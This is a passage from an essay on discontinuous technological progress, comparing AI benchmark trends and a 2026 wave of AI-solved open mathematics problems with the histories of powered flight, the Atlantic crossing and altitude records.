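Broader measures should suffer less from this problem, because different tasks have different thresholds. The research group Epoch AI examined four of them in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one score per model.
- The time horizon, from the evaluator METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time.
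- A mathematics index combines several tests, from school competitions to research-level questions.
- The fourth index comes from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Merging tests requires a common scale, even though some are much harder than others. For the mathematics index, Epoch AI assumed that a model's chance of answering a question depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

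chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model answers correctly about 5 percent of the time when its ability is three units below the question's difficulty, and about 95 percent of the time when it is three units above. As ability rises steadily, accuracy on any one question therefore changes rapidly, but an index of many questions rises much more smoothly.

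Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola like the curve for warships (the fastest). A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch fitted each one to data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It also prepared the data in four ways, for instance using only record-setting models or only the main releases from three companies. The main conclusions held in all four.

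On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well. The evidence is therefore stronger for acceleration than for a jump when reasoning models arrived, and the growth rate remains uncertain.

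WeirdML showed neither a jump nor a faster trend. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on this kind of work. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. But the exception may matter, because the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Automatic checking suits the training that produced reasoning models, so progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to check.

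The index also gives a rough size for the jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models before the change, scored 130 in June 2024. According to Epoch AI, o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored 136.6 that September. The record had been rising by about 8 points a year until then, so

size in years = 6.6 ÷ 8 − 0.23 = 0.6

That jump equals about seven months of progress, compared with four years for the jump in chess in 2008. Epoch AI's margin of error for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, so the jump could be anywhere from two to nine months. The change in the growth rate was more important. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by 6.

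In another analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration of the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The date may be early because the fitted line can bend but not jump, so it has to start climbing before a jump in the data. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizon began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. When METR introduced this measure in March 2025, it estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year. The website Globaia now gives a doubling time of four months, or an eightfold increase each year.

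Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record on the index in November 2026. It scored 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain equals about four months of progress, and the discontinuity is even smaller after subtracting the time between the two models.

Progress has sped up somewhat over the longer term. A line rising by 14 points a year from o1-mini's score would have reached about 167 by November 2026, so the new record came roughly six months early. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year before, 20 points below the new record. The margin of error on that earlier score runs from 152 to 158, so the true gain could be close to the old rate, or it could be the start of another acceleration. If progress is accelerating, one possible cause is that AI is doing a growing share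 of AI research.

Globaia's chart of the same data begins with GPT-4, at 122 points in March 2023. The record has passed from one company to another 12 times since then. So far, no company has jumped far enough ahead on this index to keep its rivals from catching up.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics changed much more abruptly. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt, in an interview with Epoch AI, still considered that contest a good guide to the hardest problems AI could solve, although AI had by then helped with a few open problems. By July AI systems had made highly significant contributions to research on their own, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which gives the unit distance problem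 as an example. (The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.)

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved about 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with its internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859.

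To measure the whole wave, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Those 34 years produced fewer than 32 solutions, or less than 0.94 a year. By AI Impacts' method,

size in years = 32 ÷ (less than 0.94) − 0.5 = more than 33

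A discontinuity of more than 33 years is well above AI Impacts' ten-year minimum, and it is unlikely to be a chance cluster, because the most problems solved in any earlier year was four. It falls short of the 100 years that AI Impacts calls large, but a jump that size is barely possible on a list of 100 problems. At a previous rate of 0.94 problems a year, solving all 100 at once would equal only about 106 years of progress.

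An older study offers a check on the past rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* followed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that about half of them were still open 100 years after someone proposed them. If the share still open halves every century, it takes

100 × ln(1 ÷ 0.68) ÷ ln 2 = 56 years

to fall from 100 percent to 68 percent. This would make the jump about 55 years. AI Impacts warns that its sample of remembered conjectures probably has several biases, but both estimates are measured in decades.

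The solutions came over several months, so monthly readings would show a change in growth rate instead of a jump. But the faster rate cannot last, because the list is fixed. At 64 problems a year, the remaining 68 would be solved in about 13 months, unless they are much harder.

### Whether a threshold explains the contrast

AI's jump in mathematics was therefore far larger than anything on the broader index:

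| Measure | Year of the jump | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings | 2008 | 4 |
| Image labeling errors | 2012 | 3 to 6 |
| Strength at Go | 2016 | about 7, a rough estimate |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, first reasoning model | 2024 | about 0.6 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, latest record | 2026 | less than 0.4 |
| Most-discussed open problems in mathematics | 2026 | more than 33 |

Part of the difference comes from measuring in years of past progress, because the index had been rising quickly while mathematicians had been solving famous problems slowly. The comparison also switches from AI's own trend to a trend that people set. Even if AI's mathematical ability improved at a constant rate, the count of solved problems would accelerate sharply once AI contributed more than people did.

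A threshold effect would make this change more abrupt. A list of open problems leaves out everything mathematicians have solved, so its easiest problems are just beyond the limit of human ability. An AI below that limit solves almost none of them, however fast it is improving. If many of the problems are only slightly beyond the limit, an AI that rises a little above it will solve a large number in a short time. Epoch AI's formula gives this result when many questions have nearly the same difficulty.

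The threshold is even sharper for long proofs. An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a 500-step argument 0.7 percent of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time would complete it 61 percent of the time. Mathematicians can use a system that usually fails if they can recognize its successes. At a success rate of 0.7 percent, 100 independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one correct proof. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof that a computer can check, and they estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000.

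The order of events also supports this explanation. AI systems solved contest problems before research problems, and a few research problems before hundreds. In some famous cases, partial results came before full solutions. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which rules out exceptions in part of the region where they were still possible. According to Leech and colleagues, the mathematician Frank Calegari called it an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. The full proof followed six weeks later, and a count of complete solutions would have missed the earlier partial result.

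Partial progress is common across open math problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which ranks problems by importance as judged by AI models, listed 243 of its 500 problems in October as open but with some special cases solved. A record of when these cases were solved would probably look smoother than a count of complete solutions.

A second possibility is that the AI systems themselves jumped but the index didn't show it. OpenAI's October results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from unreleased models, and the index scores mostly public ones, so it cannot rule out a sudden advance inside a company. The next public models suggest that any such advance was limited, since Claude Fable 5.2 was only about six months ahead of the trend. But a company's best internal model may be well ahead of the one it sells.

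A third explanation is effort. Nobody had put 4,000 open problems to a strong model and published all the results at once before OpenAI did so. Earlier models may have been able to solve some of the 372, but nobody had tried them. Leech and colleagues note that the cost per result is too low for OpenAI to have used teams of 10,000 AI agents, as it had for earlier work. So the first major successes were expensive, and the cost fell later. This partly fits AI Impacts' economic argument that buyers will pay heavily to cross a valuable threshold early. Giving the same 4,000 problems to a series of older models, each with the same budget, would be a direct way to separate effort from ability. If a threshold is responsible, the success rate should rise steeply but continuously from one model to the next, with the easier problems solved first.

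The evidence suggests that the jump was mainly a threshold effect, and that concentrated effort made it look more sudden. A threshold effect can occur without a sudden change in AI's general ability, and it explains why the jump appeared in a list of problems selected because humans had failed to solve them. An undisclosed leap in AI ability inside the companies could also have contributed.

This conclusion depends on two imperfect measures. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI ability has no scale with equal steps like degrees of temperature. It compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ. A rise from 169 to 174 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 135, and another scale could turn the index's straight line into an accelerating curve. Elo ratings have a clearer meaning, but only as chances of beating an opponent. The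 index's smoothness is therefore a fact about benchmark scores, which could conceal a large change in what AI can do in the world.

A count of solved problems is easier to interpret but treats unequal achievements as equal. Ranking problems by how often papers mention them favors old and famous questions, and ranking them by importance may give a different order. OpenAI's results covered 90 (18 percent) of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as most important, compared with 32 percent of the 100 problems on djbinder's list. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of result, so they are not estimates of the same quantity, but they show how much the percentage depends on the list.

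Such lists can also change because of bookkeeping. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of them had been solved years earlier, and their status changed when someone found or verified the old proof. Bookkeeping matters more for long lists of obscure questions. It is unlikely to explain a wave of solutions that includes the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians would notice a proof of such a famous problem.

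The types of result also don't suggest a narrow trick, such as a search program that can find counterexamples (single cases that show a conjecture to be false) but can't prove general statements. Only 21 percent of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

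## Birds and airplanes

Writers have drawn conflicting lessons about AI from the invention of the airplane. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford attacked the popular goal of building a machine whose typed conversation a judge can't tell from a person's. They compared this goal to the old ambition of flying by imitating birds, which inventors had to give up before they could build airplanes. They thought AI researchers should likewise aim for useful machines without worrying about how closely these resemble people.

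The neuroscientist David Marr used birds to argue for studying nature more deeply. In *Vision* (1982), he wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. Feathers make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. If AI is similar, its builders need a theory of what brains compute, even if they ignore how brains compute it.

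Unlike Marr, Kokotajlo argues that AI developers need neither a copy of the brain nor a theory of it, because the brain would look complicated and mysterious even if powerful AI were easy to build.

### Why a complex brain may prove little

Kokotajlo begins by supposing that developers could build powerful AI from a very simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long. Even then, he argues, human brains would look the same as they do now. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even more dangerous. A childhood ten times longer would leave more time for predators or accidents to kill the child. Evolution would therefore have favored a small brain that learns quickly, using instincts and specialized parts. It could also refine that brain without extra trials, since it was already testing millions of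 individuals over millions of generations. Some of the brain's complexity may have little to do with intelligence, because an intelligent animal with no instincts might not try to reproduce.

Suppose the brain is 99 percent likely to be complicated if powerful AI is hard to build, and 95 percent likely if it is easy. Someone who began with even odds and then learned that the brain is complicated should raise the probability that AI is hard to build from 50 percent to only 51 percent.

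The second step is that engineers can succeed without evolution's refinements if they have more of a key input, such as engine power for a given weight, because it makes the design problem easier. A better engine increases the number of designs that work, so inventors need less insight to find one. It wouldn't make every design work, though. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times stronger. Kokotajlo considers computation a key input in AI because it allows larger networks and longer training. Developers can also use it to search for better designs automatically.

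A sceptic who points to something brains do and AI doesn't must therefore show both that powerful AI needs this ability and that developers won't find it soon after they have enough computation. Kokotajlo considered this argument for the ability to learn from few examples. An AI that learns slowly could still drive trucks, because there is plenty of data on driving, but running a company or leading an army offers far fewer chances to practice. If larger networks also learn much more slowly than people, the sceptic has a good argument. Kokotajlo was not persuaded, partly because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that airplanes needed a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air. Airplanes turned out not to need the efficiency, and inventors solved control within a decade.

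### The engine data and the objections

Amogh Nanjajjar, a research assistant, collected engine data that supported Kokotajlo's guess about flight. Airplanes arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. However, Nanjajjar could not find figures for many engines, most of the steam data include the weight of the whole locomotive, and the value for bird muscle comes from one species. Kokotajlo thinks better data would not change the result much, even if the average bird's muscles were twice or half as strong. Human muscle at its best has only about a tenth of the power of bird muscle for its weight, which helps explain why people who strapped on wings could not fly.

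Several readers objected in the comments that one successful case proves little. One offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. Engineers matched the sun's temperature and pressure long ago, and an optimist who saw those as the key inputs might have expected fusion power soon afterward, but there are still no fusion power stations. Kokotajlo first replied that control may be harder in fusion than in flight, because extra engine power makes an aircraft easier to control, but extra heat may not help control a reactor. The reader answered that control wasn't the main problem, because even a perfectly controlled ounce of the sun would produce very little energy. A useful reactor therefore has to do much better than the sun.

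One weakness of the analogy, as this exchange shows, is that nature's level of performance is a convenient reference point but isn't necessarily the level an engineer needs. Bird muscle happened to be near the level needed for airplanes, while the sun was well below the level needed for fusion power. The history of flight doesn't show which of these cases the brain resembles.

Another objection was that even the ability to place every atom exactly might not help engineers much in making nanoscale robots that copy themselves as cells do, because they wouldn't know what to build. A third was that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once, so flight may be an easier problem.

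A reader also found an error in Kokotajlo's illustration of what powerful engines make possible. The essay describes a simple craft with rotors and a low center of gravity that was supposed to keep it stable. Kokotajlo later admitted that a low center of gravity does not do this. More power would still have made it easier to get the craft off the ground, but the mistake concerned control, which extra power was supposed to make easy.

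### What held flight back

The history supports Kokotajlo's emphasis on engines, but control mattered more than he allows in his essay. By 1799 the English engineer George Cayley had worked out that a machine could use fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion. In 1853 one of his gliders carried a person across a valley. Powered flight came fifty years later, and the lack of a light engine is the obvious reason for most of that delay.

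Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, studied storks, measured the lift of curved surfaces, and in 1889 published a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. He then made about 2,000 glides, steering by swinging his body from side to side. In 1896 his glider stalled in a gust, and the fall killed him.

Others put power first. In 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim ran a huge steam-powered machine along a track with guard rails to hold it down. It lifted hard enough to break a rail, and Maxim shut off the steam. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile in 1896. The US War Department then gave him $50,000 for a version that could carry a pilot. The piloted version had an excellent gasoline engine but fell into the Potomac River on both attempts, in October and December 1903. Langley blamed the launching catapult, and later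 engineers also blamed the weak wings.

Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Ohio, worked first on control. Wilbur told a meeting of engineers in Chicago in 1901 that wings and engines were already good enough, and that balancing and steering were the main problems left. In 1900 he had written that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting their wingtips. The brothers built gliders with wings that twisted in a similar way, an idea Wilbur had while idly twisting a cardboard box. It is uncertain how much they learned from birds. Decades later Orville compared learning to fly from birds to learning magic from a magician, because you notice the trick only once you know what to look for.

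The Wrights' 1901 glider produced too little lift, so they built a wind tunnel and tested as many as 200 small wings. They made hundreds of glides in 1902 before adding an engine. On December 17, 1903, their Flyer made four flights, the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds.

The Flyer was the weakest of the three large powered machines:

| Machine | Year | Horsepower | Weight with crew, in pounds | Horsepower per 100 pounds | Result |
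|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim's test machine | 1894 | about 360 | about 8,000 | 4.5 | Broke its guard rail |
| Langley's Aerodrome | 1903 | 52 | about 750 | 6.9 | Fell into the river twice |
| Wright Flyer | 1903 | 12 | about 745 | 1.6 | Flew |

A standard formula for level flight shows how the Wrights managed with so little power:

power ÷ weight = speed ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency)

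The lift-to-drag ratio is the weight the wings support for each pound of air resistance, and propeller efficiency is the share of the engine's power that becomes useful thrust. Twelve horsepower could lift the Flyer straight up at no more than 6 miles per hour. To fly at 30 miles per hour, the Flyer therefore needed a lift-to-drag ratio and propeller efficiency that multiplied to at least 5. With Langley's engine, the product would have needed to be only about 1.2, which much cruder wings and propellers could have achieved.

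Brute force and good design were interchangeable for staying in the air, as Kokotajlo supposes, but not for control. Maxim's machine had nearly three times the Flyer's power-to-weight ratio nine years earlier, but it could not be steered in free flight. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the airplane but not which decade it arrived in. The table suggests that they may have changed the date by about ten years, which is a much more serious error in a forecast made in 1894 than in one made in 1850.

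### Forecasts before 1903

Many prominent people thought airplanes would never be built. The physicist Lord Kelvin wrote in 1896 that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any kind of flying except ballooning. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that flight becomes harder as machines get larger. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. However, lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can fly if it goes 41 percent faster. By the formula above, it then needs 41 percent more power per pound. Newcomb's argument showed that larger machines need better engines, which were improving quickly, but he treated it as nearly a proof that flight was impossible.

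After Langley's first crash in October 1903, a *New York Times* editorial predicted that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared. The newspaper had based its estimate on how long evolution might need to give a bird wings. Kokotajlo rejects almost exactly this reasoning about brains.

Optimists were right that people would fly, though they did not agree on a method. Langley announced in 1897 that the skies would soon be open to travel, but he failed to build the machine. Wilbur Wright, who did build it, knew more about the problem than almost anyone alive. Yet he later recalled telling Orville in 1901, after a bad week of glider tests, that people would not fly for fifty years.

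### Airspeed and the Atlantic crossing

The first airplane, the Wright Flyer of 1903, was less than a quarter as fast as a German electric railcar that had reached about 130 miles per hour that October. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds no jump in 1903, but its data begin that year, so there is no earlier trend to compare against. The only jump it finds worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2 raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour, a gain of 19 years. Speed records then grew faster for a time, but this did not last, and *Slowdown* (Ammous, 2017) notes that planes in service can no longer match the records of four decades earlier.

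A far larger jump appears in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. In June 1919 the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at an average of 106 knots (122 miles per hour). Passenger ships had held the record until then. Their best speed had risen from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909, or 0.2213 knots a year, so

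size in years = (106 − 26.06) ÷ 0.2213 − 9.7 = 351

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* counts this 1919 flight as a jump for passengers, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* counts it as a jump for weapons, although nobody sent a weapon across the ocean that year. The military measure is based only on what a real vehicle could have carried, and until missiles arrived, the vehicle used was always the fastest passenger vehicle.

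Grace explains the jump as a threshold effect. The Flyer's top speed of 30 miles per hour equaled the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. On equal terms it was probably not ahead at all, since a ship's average speed over thousands of miles is harder to achieve than a brief top speed.

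The first airplane could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing required about 1,600 miles. Airplanes became faster every year, but this did not affect the record for the fastest crossing until their range was long enough. Sixteen years of improvement then changed the record all at once. Stopping on the way was not a good substitute for range. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's non-stop flight, another crew crossed in stages and took more than ten days, although their longest hop covered over half the ocean in about 15 hours.

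If airplanes had been able to cross from the start, and their speed had risen evenly from 26 to 106 knots, they would have gained about 5 knots a year. The first year's gain would have counted as a discontinuity of 22 years, and later gains would have formed a new, much faster trend. Because airplanes at first lacked the range to cross, the record instead shows a single jump sixteen times as large as that first year's gain.

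A forecaster who tracked range and speed separately could have predicted the jump, whereas one who looked only at a chart of Atlantic crossings would have seen eighty years of slightly faster ships. Airplane range grew from 852 feet to 1,600 miles in fifteen and a half years, doubling about every 14 months on average. The *Daily Mail* newspaper had offered a large prize for flying across the Atlantic before the First World War interrupted the attempts, so people plainly thought it was achievable.

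The practical effects took longer than the jump suggests. Airlines did not begin regular transatlantic passenger service by airplane until 1939.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The comparison is a sound argument that powerful AI is possible, because birds show that heavy things can fly and brains show that matter can think. Language models also fit Hayes and Ford's claim that machines need not copy nature closely. The models' artificial neurons are crude simplifications of nerve cells, and developers train them with backpropagation, a method of tracing errors backward through the network that brains probably don't use. Researchers have tried more realistic neurons and learning rules, and mostly found that they work less well.

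However, developers kept some ideas from the brain, just as the Wrights kept wings. Networks of simple connected units came from early attempts to model nervous systems, and they outperformed programs with hand-written rules that had no basis in biology. Developers also depart from Hayes and Ford's advice by first training language models to predict human writing, and this imitation of people turned out to be a route to useful machines. Aviation has no equivalent, since Lilienthal could watch storks but had no way to train a glider on recordings of their flight.

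Marr's demand for theory has held up less well. Developers built capable models without a good account of how brains produce language, and they understand only part of how the models do it. The Wrights also worked from measurements and tests, with little theory. They did not need to explain how birds fly, though understanding helped them correct a wing that produced too little lift.

Progress since 2021 also supports Kokotajlo's negative argument. AI has advanced from middling arithmetic to proofs of famous conjectures, even though the brain is still mysterious and AI models learn slowly. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for training models on little text, estimate that a child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments in 2024, over 100,000 times as many. Learning that slowly would disable a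 person, just as an airliner's fuel consumption would kill a goose. Slow learning may still matter for the work that Kokotajlo's imagined sceptic had in mind, such as running a company, where there is little to practice on.

The comparison is much less useful for setting a date. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters, and it could do many things that GPT-2 could not, so size did act somewhat like engine power. But progress also sped up when developers changed how they trained models, as the reasoning models of 2024 show. Predicting a date from the comparison also requires knowing how much computation a brain performs, on which estimates differ enormously, and whether matching it is the right target. Kokotajlo wanted someone to study other inventions that had a natural model, to see whether flight was typical. The fusion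 dispute suggests that the results would vary from one invention to another.

The history of flight resembles that of AI fairly closely in how suddenly progress came. In both, the first machines were poor and improved steadily, and a large jump appeared only in a measure with a threshold. For the Atlantic crossing of 1919, the threshold was the width of the ocean, and for the wave of mathematical problems solved in 2026, it was the difficulty of the unsolved problems. The analogy deserves only modest credit for predicting this. Grace asked in 2020 whether such thresholds were a common cause of jumps, but people who compared AI to airplanes were mostly arguing about whether and when AI would succeed, and did not forecast a jump of this kind.

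### What birds can still do

Airplanes can carry hundreds of people across an ocean, but unlike birds, no airliner can land on a branch, take off from a marsh, heal a torn wing or refuel on insects. Some of the remaining gaps reflect buyers' preferences more than engineering limits. Sailplanes soar on rising air much as buzzards do, and helicopters need no runway. AI Impacts (2020) compared the energy efficiency of flying animals and machines, including a model airplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of gasoline. Engineers can build aircraft that use very little fuel when that is the goal, but such aircraft carry almost nothing.

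AI's abilities are uneven too. Models have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century, but have improved more slowly at unusual machine-learning tasks that developers haven't trained them on. This fits the pattern loosely, since a machine that works differently from its natural counterpart will usually have different strengths. The causes differ somewhat, though. Airliners can't perch because nobody would pay for it, whereas AI is often weak at things people would pay a great deal for, such as learning a new job from a few days' experience. Companies are working hard to fix these weaknesses.

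If an ability that AI lacks is like flapping, AI can become very powerful without it. If it is like control, more computation alone may produce something like Langley's Aerodrome, which had plenty of power but no way to stay in the air. In 1903, it took a flight to show which of a bird's abilities an airplane needed.

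## Ladders, towers and rockets

Airplanes have improved enormously since 1903, but none can fly to the moon, because wings need air. Some critics think today's AI is in the same position. A method can improve for decades and be very useful without ever reaching its supporters' goal.

The argument is older than the methods people now use it against. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected to AI researchers who treated each working program as a first step toward a thinking machine. Calling something a first step assumes that a path leads from it to the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted Bar-Hillel's name for this mistake, the first-step fallacy. He was still accusing the field of it in 2012, when he compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. His brother Stuart made the comparison to the monkey in the tree.

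Mitchell found the same habit in descriptions of IBM's Deep Blue and Watson programs and of GPT-3, and argued that skill at a narrow task need not lie on a continuum with general intelligence. Earlier methods had stalled. Expert systems, which followed rules taken from human specialists, attracted heavy investment in the 1980s but failed in situations their rules didn't cover. Researchers in the same period got neural networks to handle simple examples but not complex problems. Neural networks later succeeded, once developers had huge datasets, faster chips and better training methods, so a stall doesn't prove that a method has reached its limit.

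The roboticist Rodney Brooks included the ladder story in a longer comparison in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020. Early AI is like balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (the training of large neural networks) is like the engine that made airplanes possible. Human-level AI is like reaching the moon. Brooks expects current AI to change the world as much as airplanes did, but he thinks that even a century of improving its basic architecture will not produce human-level intelligence. He thinks that will take the equivalent of rockets, which share some technology with airplanes but work on different principles.

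Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. A planet as dense as the Earth but twice as wide would have twice the surface gravity, and chemical rockets might not be able to reach orbit from it, so the next method might fail too. Brooks admits that he held these beliefs before he looked for an analogy, so the comparison explains his view without adding evidence for it. A reader replied that only empty space lies between the Earth and the moon, whereas many useful systems lie between today's AI and a human-level one. The reader preferred a comparison with organic chemistry, in which people once thought a vital force was necessary and chemists then made one compound after another.

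Critics of language models now make the same argument without the moon analogy. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) describes an influential view that these models only match patterns and are a dead end. It quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, saying that today's systems "are all forms of System 1", meaning fast, intuitive thinking without deliberate reasoning. LeCun wants to replace them with systems that learn how the world works and can simulate it.

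If the comparison holds, progress with the current method will level off short of human-level AI, and success will require a different method. If that method is as superior to the current one as rockets were to balloons, success may also come suddenly.

### The altitude record

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) follows the greatest height above the launch site that any man-made object has reached. It finds six jumps of more than ten years:

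| Year | Object | Height in kilometers | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Balloon | 4 | 1,032 |
| 1803 | Balloon | 7.3 | 1,693 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | 42.3 | 227 |
| 1942 | V-2 rocket | 85 | 120 |
| 1944 | V-2 rocket | 174.6 | 11 |
| 1957 | Metal pellets | 864,000 | 35 |

The two balloon figures depend on guesses about earlier centuries. The highest object before 1783 may have been debris from a gunpowder explosion in 1280. AI Impacts estimates that the debris rose about 2.5 kilometers, and kites may have flown almost as high. Neither balloon jump is on AI Impacts' list of large and robust discontinuities, though the 1784 jump would still be large if earlier progress had been ten times as fast as estimated.

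The Paris Gun is on that list, but AI Impacts has published conflicting accounts of the record it broke. In a 2020 summary, Grace wrote that the gun fired 25 miles up and that the previous record was around 1 mile, also by a German gun. That can't be right, because the table above has a balloon at 7.3 kilometers, or 4.5 miles, in 1803. Uncrewed balloons had reached about 15 kilometers by 1893. The other gun was a naval gun of 1914, nicknamed Max, for which the altitude page gives no height. At its longest range, Max fired a shell 47.5 kilometers at an angle of 55 degrees. If the path was roughly a parabola, the shell's greatest height was

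height = range × tan(angle) ÷ 4 = 47.5 × 1.43 ÷ 4 = 17 kilometers

This figure also nearly reproduces AI Impacts' result. A record that rises in a straight line from 2.7 kilometers in 1783 to 17 in 1914 gains 0.109 kilometers a year, so

size in years = (42.3 − 17) ÷ 0.109 − 4 = 228

The previous record was therefore probably about 17 kilometers (a little over 10 miles), so the Paris Gun raised it by a factor of 2.5, not 25.

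Guns were centuries old, so that jump does not fit the pattern of a new method replacing an old one. Grace suggests that a gun like this had been feasible for some time but not worth building. It fired a small shell, wore out its barrels quickly and was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city, and the German army wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians.

The V-2, a German missile of the Second World War, was a new method, but the size of its jump in the table depends heavily on the curve used for the earlier trend. It was about 120 years ahead of a straight-line trend from 1783 to 1918, but only about 10 years ahead if the record grew by a constant percentage over that period.

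Balloons did what the sceptics' comparison predicts. A balloon stops rising when the air it displaces weighs no more than the balloon does. Air density halves roughly every 5 kilometers up, so a balloon of the same weight needs about twice the volume for each further 5 kilometers. An uncrewed balloon reached 51.8 kilometers in 1972. In 2013, a balloon made of plastic film less than three thousandths of a millimeter thick set a record of 53.7 kilometers. In 41 years, engineers had gained less than 2 of the roughly 384,000 kilometers to the moon.

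### Rockets had their own trend

A chart of the altitude record shows only the highest object of each period, so a new method doesn't appear until it takes the lead. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fueled rocket rose 41 feet in 1926, when the record was more than 26 miles. By 1942 the V-2 had reached 85 kilometers, so the height of rockets had doubled about every 16 months on average. The overall record had taken 135 years to grow sixteenfold. A separate chart of rocket altitudes would have shown their steep rise while they were still below the record.

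A rocket carried the 1957 pellets up, and an explosive charge fired them into orbit around the sun. They were 35 years ahead of the record for all objects, but Grace notes that they would have been less surprising against a trend line for liquid-fueled rockets alone.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) shows the same effect for people. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight reached 327 kilometers, 23 years ahead of the trend in rocket-powered aircraft. The latest of these aircraft, the American X-15, had been improving faster than its predecessors. A forecaster who extrapolated from the X-15 alone would have been only 5 years off, but would have had to rely on two records, one of them set two weeks before Gagarin's flight.

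Apollo 8, the first flight to take people to the moon, was hardly a discontinuity, because progress was already so fast. In 1968 it flew 377,349 kilometers from the Earth, about 276 times as far as the previous record. But crewed spacecraft had gone from 336 to 1,369 kilometers between 1964 and 1966, and at that rate Apollo 8 was 5 years early. Including Gagarin's flight in the trend raises this to 19 years.

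The missile that could cross the Atlantic is the best example of a jump that someone could have forecast. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 traveled at roughly 10,000 knots, and AI Impacts puts it about 500 years ahead of the trend for ships and airplanes. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees has

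horizontal speed = √(range × gravity ÷ 2)

Over the shortest crossing, which is 1,600 miles, this comes to about 6,900 knots. To avoid a jump of a hundred years, the missile would have had to fly slower than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometers.

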